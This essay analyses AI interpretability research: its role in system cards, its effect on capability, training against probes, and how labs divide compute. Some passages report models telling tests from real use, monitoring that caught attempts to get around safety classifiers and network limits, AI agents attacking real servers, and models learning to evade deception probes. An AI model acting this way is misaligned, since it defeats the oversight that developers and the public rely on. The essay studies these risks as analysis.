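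Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected the model's behaviour so far. It promised to keep watching the trend. The finding is useful for judging tests, but again it is a reason for caution about other evidence rather than a newly discovered fault.

Interpretability has the same role in the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, where about five of more than 190 pages cover the model's internals, in a chapter on how reliable the rest of the alignment assessment is. The summary's case for the model rests mainly on simulated conversations and on monitoring of staff use inside the company. The monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately.

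In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not anything it had found in activations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, refers back to the August risk report and also rates the risk as low. Anthropic still released both versions, but limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

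Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its safety claims on the simulated conversations, which it calls the company's most comprehensive alignment test. It adds that outside evaluators tested the model before release and the company's own tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The evidence that the public summaries give for the verdict is almost entirely about behaviour, though interpretability may have informed decisions in ways they don't mention.

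OpenAI's system cards report how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to look for one danger chosen in advance. Neither of these involves searching a new model's activations for faults that nobody has thought of.

### The break-ins of 2026

Real incidents are a harder test than planted faults, because nobody chose them to suit a method. According to Lindsey, interpretability helped explain the attacks that AI agents carried out on real people and systems in 2026. There is no evidence that it helped discover them.

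Ordinary tests before release had also led Anthropic to judge the risk very low, so this isn't quite a case of looking inside missing something that outside testing found. Rare behaviour is hard for either approach to catch. The attempts that Anthropic's monitoring caught with Opus 5 occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one case.

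Internal methods could do better than that only if a dangerous tendency showed in the model's activations while it was doing something harmless. One encouraging sign is that words such as "fraud" appeared in the J-space of the model that Anthropic trained to sabotage code, even on ordinary requests. But researchers had planted that tendency and knew what to look for.

Anthropic also had a partial warning, because its June report on Mythos 5 had already linked reckless actions with an internal awareness that they were wrong. That finding wasn't a prediction that a model would attack a real company, and Anthropic gave it too little weight to change the rating. This suggests that better tools wouldn't be enough by themselves. Someone also has to decide in advance which internal findings would delay a release or raise the estimate of risk, and by how much.

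Examining a model's internals may help most in explaining the incidents, because the same outward behaviour could have opposite causes. In the honeypots, recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5 behave better. In a cybersecurity exercise, where the model's task is to break into things, believing that everything is part of the exercise could make it behave worse. If it attacked a real company's server, it might have mistaken the server for a practice target, or it might have known that the server was real.

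The model's written reasoning might show which it was, if the model wrote down its assumption and the text was accurate. Otherwise, researchers could replay the attack in a sealed environment and steer the model towards treating the target as real, as Anthropic did with the honeypots. If that stopped the attack and steering with random features didn't, it would be more likely that the model had misunderstood its situation.

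## Whether understanding can be kept apart from capability gains

If researchers found that an AI agent had attacked a real server because it mistook the server for a practice target, the agent's developer would train the next model to tell the difference. That would make the model safer and probably also better at paid security work, since customers want an agent that attacks only the machines they have asked it to test.

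So people who call interpretability independent of capability need to explain what they mean. They may mean that researchers have another motive, such as catching deception. They may mean that the research has no effect on what models can do. Or they may mean that it deserves funding even if it doesn't change what models can do. Amodei's seven reasons require only this last claim.

Research can deserve funding for its own results and still make models more capable. Suppose a safety check costs a developer $6 million and is worth $10 million. The developer should fund it even if it improves no model, and should still fund it if the research also makes models worth $3 million more to customers. But people who think faster AI progress does harm might put the harm from the extra capability at $8 million. By their estimate, the total for society is 10 + 3 − 6 − 8 = −1, a net loss of $1 million,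 so they should oppose the research or want its findings kept private. The size of the effect on capability therefore matters most to people worried about AI, who are also the most likely to support interpretability.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents mechanistic interpretability as a way to address safety problems. It describes induction heads, parts of the network that continue patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later another "Mrs", an induction head predicts "Dalloway". The paper suggests that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence was causal in small, simplified models but only correlational in larger ones.

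Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere soon used the idea to design an alternative to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, and the computation they need grows almost in proportion to the text's length, but they were worse at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why by giving small models two exercises related to induction heads. In one, the model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, it is given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer 2, because 2 followed the first "a".

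| Two-layer model | Recall after a marker | Recall of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78% |
| H3 (new design) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the older designs had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens that were far apart. They built H3 to do both. One part records recent tokens, another stores a token for the rest of the text, and multiplication lets the layer check whether the current token matches an earlier one.

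H3 also did better than Gated State Spaces on ordinary web text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer, the standard design built on attention. With two attention layers added, H3 reached 19.6 and beat the transformer. But Gated State Spaces reached 19.8 with the same addition, so H3's design made little difference once the models had a little attention.

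In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues extended the exercises and used them to design a model without attention. At 335 million weights, it matched a transformer's performance while using 20% less computation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the two papers, quotes Poli and colleagues as saying that their work "would not have been possible without" several inspirations, including research on the mechanisms of transformers.

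So findings published for safety helped people design more efficient models, but the effect on leading models seems to have been small. Replying to the post, the researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that others had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew none of these had lasted as models grew. His comment is a few years old, though GPT-6 Astra is still a kind of transformer. Chan also cautioned that so few advances of any kind last that these cases are weak evidence, and a single lasting one could have a large effect.

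### Repairing the training data and the product

Explanations can also help developers repair existing models. Anthropic's researchers found faulty training examples this way when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. Fixing this kind of error improves the product, regardless of why the researchers investigated it.

Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, wants to catch such faults before a model learns them. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes a way to estimate what one piece of text would teach a model. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, researchers calculate

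effect = average over all tokens of f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's activity, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how training on the text pushes the model's activations. A feature scores highly if the text activates it and training pushes along its direction. When McGrath tried this on arithmetic written in pirate style, the affected features included ones for mathematics and pirate talk, but also for phrases beginning with "So".

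A developer might want the model to learn the mathematics but not the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from each update fails, because the model finds another way to represent pirate talk. Goodfire claims to have algorithms that avoid this, so far for relatively simple behaviours. Testers had sensed ChatGPT's excessive flattery before release, and Goodfire has also suggested that better tools might have helped OpenAI trace its cause, though nobody has shown that they would have.

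Interpretability can also improve a product while it runs. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and five colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire, tried to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims made by Gemma 3 12B as supported or false, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. The correction could go into the answer before Gemma continued writing.

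The researchers reduced hallucinations by 58% after training Gemma to make better corrections and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each one. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer mistakes by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, so that they could influence what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections resolving the original errors. With the same kind of monitoring, Gemma without this training hallucinated about 31% less. A customer would therefore have to keep the probes running to get most of the benefit.

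Gemma's scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so by that measure the researchers had not made it more capable. But a lawyer who used it to look up cases would probably find it more capable.

### The commercial case

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic therefore has a commercial motive for the research, but that motive is not necessarily to make models more capable, because a bank that pays for an explanation of a loan decision does not need a model that can solve harder problems.

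Goodfire's business depends more directly on improving models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from investors including Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a "model design environment" that uses interpretability to train, change and monitor models. It also claims that training informed by interpretability halved a model's hallucinations, but does not specify how much of the reduction depends on the probes.

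The investment is evidence of what investors hope for, not of how well the methods work. Amodei and Goodfire both have commercial interests, and they are not independent of each other, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire.

Nanda doubts that the leading AI companies would pay Goodfire much for training methods. In the discussion below his February 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he guessed that they would pay no more than about $25 million for a method they could rediscover themselves. He thought companies that adapt open models were more likely to be customers.

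### Whether to publish findings that could speed up AI

H3 alarmed some people who cared about AI safety. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* calls the effect on capability a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, and suggests learning from the military, whose scientists share findings with one another but not with the public. But it also says that AI probably can't be made safe without very good interpretability and that secrecy would slow the research badly, and it ends undecided about whether to publish.

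One commenter argued that capability researchers would get most of the benefit from open publication, because their work is easier and there are more of them. If 1,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers read a paper, and 1% of each group find a use for it, the paper helps ten capability projects and one safety project. Another commenter replied that an eleventh way to improve a model may add little if researchers already have ten, whereas one workable method for an unsolved safety problem could be very valuable.

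Others in the discussion thought interpretability was still too weak to do much for capability, and that a thriving academic field was worth having even if some of its findings helped capability research. But if the tools are too weak to help capability researchers, they may also be too weak to make anyone safer.

Secrecy would not separate understanding from capability at the three companies. If Anthropic withheld a finding, its own capability researchers could still use it, but competitors and outside critics could not. Drori could find the weakness in OpenAI's pruning method, and the Bonn researchers could find similar persona features in other models, because OpenAI had published its work. It therefore seems right to publish by default, except for findings that amount to instructions for building a more capable model. That exception would not have prevented H3's development, though, because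 the paper on induction heads contained no such instructions.

### Training on the signals meant for testing

Amodei wants to keep interpretability mainly for testing models. Some safety researchers go further and call its use in training "the most forbidden technique", because they fear that a model will learn to evade the tool instead of behaving better.

A model with two activations shows how that could happen. Suppose a probe for deception reads only the first activation, and a deceptive answer produces (3, 2), so the probe's score is 3. If the developer adds the score to the training loss, training changes the weights in the way that lowers the loss fastest. The activations might become (0, 5), with the second now carrying the information that was in the first, so that the probe's score is zero even though the model is as deceptive as before.

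The developer could instead use the score as a reward. Training would then favour answers that scored well, without calculating how to change the activations to lower the score. Nanda finds this less worrying. A commenter expected it to be worse, because the model might learn to evade probes in general rather than just one. Nanda replied that researchers should test this experimentally. He also pointed out that the reward models AI companies have historically used are essentially probes on a network's last layer, and that they don't seem to have badly harmed interpretability.

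Prasad and colleagues added a further safeguard when they trained Gemma to correct itself:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

Because the terms are multiplied, an answer that is illegible or off the subject gets no reward, however highly the probe scores it. During training, the probe reads only the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as the copy processes the new text, so the model in training can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, but Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging for efforts to reduce hallucinations. A model with a secret aim might be a harder case, because fooling the probe could serve that aim.

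Researchers can also change a model's activations during training. In a 2025 experiment known as CAFT, Nanda and his colleagues removed directions for unwanted concepts from the activations, to stop the model from learning more than they intended. Nanda reports that this worked to some extent. He explains that training tends to take the easiest route. If a model can do well only by defeating the intervention, it probably will, but if it can also do well in an acceptable way, the intervention only needs to make the unwanted way harder. For example, a model trained on bad car advice could learn to be wrong about cars without adopting a toxic persona.

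Critics reply that developers need a way to check a model that was not used in training it. If they have trained the model's behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they have trained the reasoning, they can still check the activations. Once they have trained on the activations, they have nothing deeper to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and some may keep working when others fail. Goodfire proposes using faster tools in training and keeping slower ones, such as activation oracles, for testing. It concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the tools can be of one another. The tools kept for testing would also have to work, and in AuditBench the internal tools, including activation oracles, added little beyond what ordinary chat with the model provided.

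Nanda is not sure there is much to lose yet, because he considers interpretability's role in system cards experimental and says he has no lie detector he trusts. That is a good reason to allow research on small models, which he defends, but a weaker reason to train a commercial model this way, because the developer could be giving up a safeguard that might become reliable later. One critic feared that companies would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved it hides problems.

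Researchers could test this by planting a secret aim in a model, training against one probe, and checking whether tools they kept out of training still find it. They should repeat the test with a probe they retrain every hundred steps or so. Nanda expects the retrained probe to do more damage, because the model would have to become hard to probe in general.

He also guesses that training on internals purely to improve capability, for example to make a model write tidier code, would harm safety tests less than training on them to make it safe, since an auditor doesn't need to catch untidy code. If he is right, a rule that banned interpretability in training for capability but allowed it for safety would allow the use that does more harm to safety tests.

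### AI systems as interpretability researchers

More capable models can in turn help people understand models. Anthropic has used AI to label features, and in 2025 Amodei wrote that the company was working on ways to automate the search for circuits.

AI could save a lot of work by labelling features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working features. At one minute each, a person would need 200,000 hours to label them, or 100 years of full-time work. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would take more than 8,000 years to label. If AI writes the labels, a person can check a random sample of 1,000 in about 17 hours. But if 5% of the sample were wrong, that would suggest about 600,000 of the 12 million labels were wrong, and the check would not identify most of them.

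Using AI to speed up research narrows the gap between capability and understanding only if it speeds up interpretability sufficiently more than capability work. As a crude example, suppose capability advances four steps a year and interpretability two, so the gap grows by two steps a year. If AI triples both speeds, capability advances twelve steps and interpretability six, so the gap grows by six. To stop the gap from growing, AI would have to speed up interpretability twice as much as capability.

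Interpretability has some advantages here because much of the work is repetitive and agents can run thousands of experiments on the same model at once. The results so far are mixed. Cammarata's AI-assisted work on GPT-2 suggests that better models can make an old one easier to understand, but GPT-2 has not changed since 2019, so the work doesn't show whether understanding can keep up as models become more complicated. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent usually failed to find the planted fault.

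Capability research also has clearer scores for AI agents to improve than interpretability does. Goodfire argues that designing models gives interpretability a similar target, because researchers can measure whether training produced the result they wanted. But an agent could meet that target by getting better at controlling models without explaining them. OpenAI's 2023 method, which scores descriptions of neurons by how well they predict the neurons' activations, is closer to a measure of understanding. But it rewards agents mainly for explaining what a model does often, and dangerous mechanisms may activate only rarely.

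## How the companies rank interpretability against capability work

AI agents can take over more interpretability research only if a company gives them chips to run on. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI must each divide their chips, researchers and money between interpretability, other safety research and capability work. None of them publishes a separate figure for interpretability, so outsiders can't compare it directly with capability work. The closest figure is Anthropic's for all its safety research.

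### Six percent of Anthropic's research compute

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gives figures on how the company divides its computing power. Safety work, which covers alignment research, interpretability and evaluations, took 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% in research led by AI agents, so it must have been below 6% in the rest.

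The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. That rule could matter a lot for interpretability because the same work can serve both goals. For example, Anthropic's researchers tested a safety tool and improved the product when they traced Claude's stray Russian answers to faulty training examples.

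One week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute and a training run uses 40. When the run ends, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60) until the next run starts, although the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), makes it possible to attach rough amounts of money to these percentages. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate how the company's spending on compute and infrastructure divided up in the first half of 2026:

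| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

If the July week was typical and compute costs Anthropic the same whatever it's used for, then 6% of the $5.93 billion, or about $360 million, went to safety research over six months. The true figure could be lower, since the $5.93 billion includes internal use that isn't research, or higher, since Anthropic counted conservatively. The share that went to interpretability is unknown.

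A tenth of the $360 million would be $36 million. That would be a huge amount of computing power for a university laboratory, but it is only 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use.

### Whether Anthropic has "doubled down"

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and investing in startups that worked on it. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, up from about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Even if the interpretability team had literally doubled its compute use over that year, its share would have fallen by more than half.

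An interpretability team can also grow while becoming a smaller share of a company's staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up roughly 170% in a year, which implies just under 2,000 a year earlier. If the interpretability team had grown from 50 people to 100 in that time (both invented numbers), its share of staff would have fallen from 2.5% to 1.9%.

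Anthropic lists 35 posts on interpretability, about 15% of the posts in the seven fields on its list. It lists 50 on alignment and 38 by the team that stress-tests its models for dangerous abilities. But these posts go back several years, and companies keep much of their capability research secret, so interpretability's share of the research is probably much smaller.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of the three companies' publications. A version published as *safety blogs* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. According to the analysis, readers should discount the difference between Google DeepMind and the other two because the comparison mixes a list of academic papers with posts that companies chose to put on their websites. The analysis also measures safety research as a whole rather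 than interpretability specifically.

Findings from Anthropic's interpretability team now appear regularly in the company's system cards, but only Anthropic knows whether the team has grown faster or slower than the rest of the company.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The team was supposed to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are. Its plan included automated interpretability, in which AI would search for problems inside a model.

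The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, promised 20,000 of them, and then tripled its total every year. After three years it would have 2.7 million chips, and the promised share would have fallen from 20% to 0.7%.

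The team apparently didn't get even that much compute. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, based on about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

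That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. If this means 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time, the pledge is now much larger, at 540,000 chips in the example. But many more activities could count towards it, perhaps including the filters that screen customers' requests. Unless OpenAI defines its terms and regularly reports how much computing it gives to safety, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the pledge.

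OpenAI's interpretability research continued after the Superalignment team ended. The paper on GPT-4's autoencoder came out about three weeks later, and by late 2025 the company again had a mechanistic interpretability team, though it had not publicly promised the team any compute. OpenAI may publish more figures if it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has filed confidentially for an offering, but that Altman has said it won't happen this year.

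### Google DeepMind and Amodei's appeal to rivals

Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was one of several subteams in the AGI Safety and Alignment group. The whole group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point.

A current headcount would be hard to interpret anyway, because some of the team's work, such as the shutdown investigation and the Gemini probes, explains little about a model's internals. Counting the whole team would overstate how many people are trying to explain Gemini's internal workings, but counting only the people tracing circuits would leave out much of the work the team considers useful.

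Amodei wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and strongly encouraged them to allocate more resources to the field. He gave no figures for any of the three companies, so it is impossible to check whether the other two took his advice or whether Anthropic gives interpretability a larger share of its resources than they do.

### What interpretability competes with

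Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and assigns it wherever it will be most productive, according to CNN Chile. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, Tom's Hardware notes, but it says customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve paying customers. At that average rate, an extra $10 million of compute given to a team could have earned $68 million from customers instead.

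Interpretability also competes with the development of new models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers releasing increasingly capable models essential for attracting customers, and that it warns investors that stronger safeguards can delay those releases. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. On that plan, capability research both attracts customers and speeds up the next round of research. Interpretability has commercial value only where it improves a product or reassures a buyer.

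Despite commercial pressure, Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, the Indian Express reports. The delay was costly, but its purpose was security, not a better understanding of any model.

The two kinds of research also need many of the same people, since someone who can train an autoencoder on Claude's activations could probably help to train Claude. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to keep investing in interpretability. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company will have to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe, "even more so than it has already". He also said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to train and release its models. Three weeks earlier, though,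 Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as making a general slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining in.

Anthropic's legal structure allows its leaders to keep such promises but doesn't require them to. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the prospectus, but capability work and interpretability both fit that purpose,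 so it doesn't settle how much either should get.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an argument about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions included deals for $500 billion in compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a safety policy that no longer commits the company to slow down alone. Amodei replied with a list that included delaying Claude Mythos, aggressively filtering requests about biology, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Neither list includes interpretability research, though Amodei's includes Anthropic's detailed reports on its models, which draw on that research.

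Those reports may be Anthropic's most dependable reason to give the team resources. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models, Anthropic publishes a risk report with supporting evidence every three to six months. As models get better at recognising tests, ordinary test results become less convincing, and the company has a greater need for researchers who can read activations. But these deadlines also favour a quick analysis of the next model over work that might take three years.

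The policy also doesn't guarantee interpretability a role. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the policy is designed around flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic can choose what evidence to use in that argument, and so far it has relied mostly on behavioural evidence.

### The next chip and the next researcher

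If a company gave interpretability 1% of its research compute, that small share wouldn't by itself show that the company should give it more. That depends on how much good one more chip would do there compared with elsewhere, which can be very different from the good an average chip does.

Research usually has diminishing returns, because people do the most promising projects first. With invented numbers:

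| Units of compute for interpretability | Total value | Average value per unit | Value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose one more unit of capability work is worth 3 to the company. Three units of interpretability work are worth an average of 6 each, but the third adds only 2, so the company would gain by moving that unit to capability work. If the company has 200 units in total, it should put two of them, or 1%, into interpretability.

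This is the right share for the company. Someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous might value the next unit of capability work at only 1, and would then want interpretability to keep its third unit. So two people can agree on how productive interpretability is and still disagree about its budget.

The real values depend on what is holding the research back. More chips would clearly help with the methods that need the most compute, such as natural language autoencoders and OpenAI's sparse models. They would have helped less in AuditBench, where the investigating agent sometimes had good evidence from the autoencoder and didn't know what to do with it. Amodei thought in 2025 that people could study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources and that the field needed many more of them, which suggests that researchers were scarcer than chips. (He was also recruiting.)

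AI agents may be changing that. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. Over 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. At that price, $360 million would pay for 20,000 such projects, but nobody has a list of 20,000 important safety problems on which agents can so easily measure their own progress. The value of each additional project might therefore fall from very high for the first few hundred to almost nothing for the last few hundred.

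Interpretability also competes with other safety research. Nanda's team argued that one more researcher would do more good on a measurable safety problem than on complete reverse-engineering, which could be true even if all the past work on reverse-engineering was worth doing. Similarly, in AuditBench, prompting with a helper model helped the agent far more than the internal tools did, so a developer who wanted to find planted faults in early 2026 should have put any extra money into better prompting. But steering gave Anthropic some evidence of how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, which prompting alone could not have provided.

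The small share does make it easier to argue for giving safety more compute. If safety has 6% of Anthropic's research compute, doubling it would take only about 6% of the compute from everything else. Capability research would hardly slow down, so the extra safety work would not need to be very productive to be worthwhile, at least for people who already think capability research is moving too fast.

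### Rules and money from governments

A company that pays for interpretability gets only some of the benefit. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to detect deception and publishes it, OpenAI's models become safer too, which also protects people who have never used either company's products. This is a standard argument for public funding, and the White House adopted a version of it in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by the defence research agency DARPA. Public money can support university researchers who study open models, but it can't give them access to Claude's activations.

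Amodei wants governments to make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He thinks it would be premature to require companies to scan their models, because interpretability methods are too undeveloped for a law to specify what to do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them choose their methods, so a company could comply without using interpretability.

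Disclosure could also encourage the wrong work. If customers and regulators judged companies by the number of pages on interpretability in a system card, companies would have a reason to write more pages. A rule requiring them to report error rates on models with planted faults would be much harder to satisfy with little effort.

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went beyond disclosure and urged the industry to slow down. Moran (2026) summarises the aim as giving safety and interpretability time to catch up, in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. This condition matters because a company that slows capability work could instead use the freed researchers and chips to serve more customers.

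In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring such a shift by having companies log every use of their chips and publish the totals. In their example, which is not based on any company's data, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Audits that accurate could detect a drop from 66% to 20%, but they might miss a doubling of a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

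Somebody would also have to decide what counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than miss real capability research, though they would exempt narrow safety work. Interpretability that feeds into training, such as Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations, might well count as capability research. A company with a limited budget for capability research would then have a reason to reserve interpretability for testing models, as Amodei wants. This would hardly affect projects that use little compute.

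The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a milder proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare now but act only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Governments would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. Only the shift to safety work would help interpretability, which would have to compete with every other kind of safety research for the money.

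Measurements of compute would still miss work that mostly needs people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose also tracking how researchers spend their time and whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor figures like its 6%. If they separately reported the chips and researchers' hours used for interpretability, people could see how much Amodei's doubling down had added to that work.
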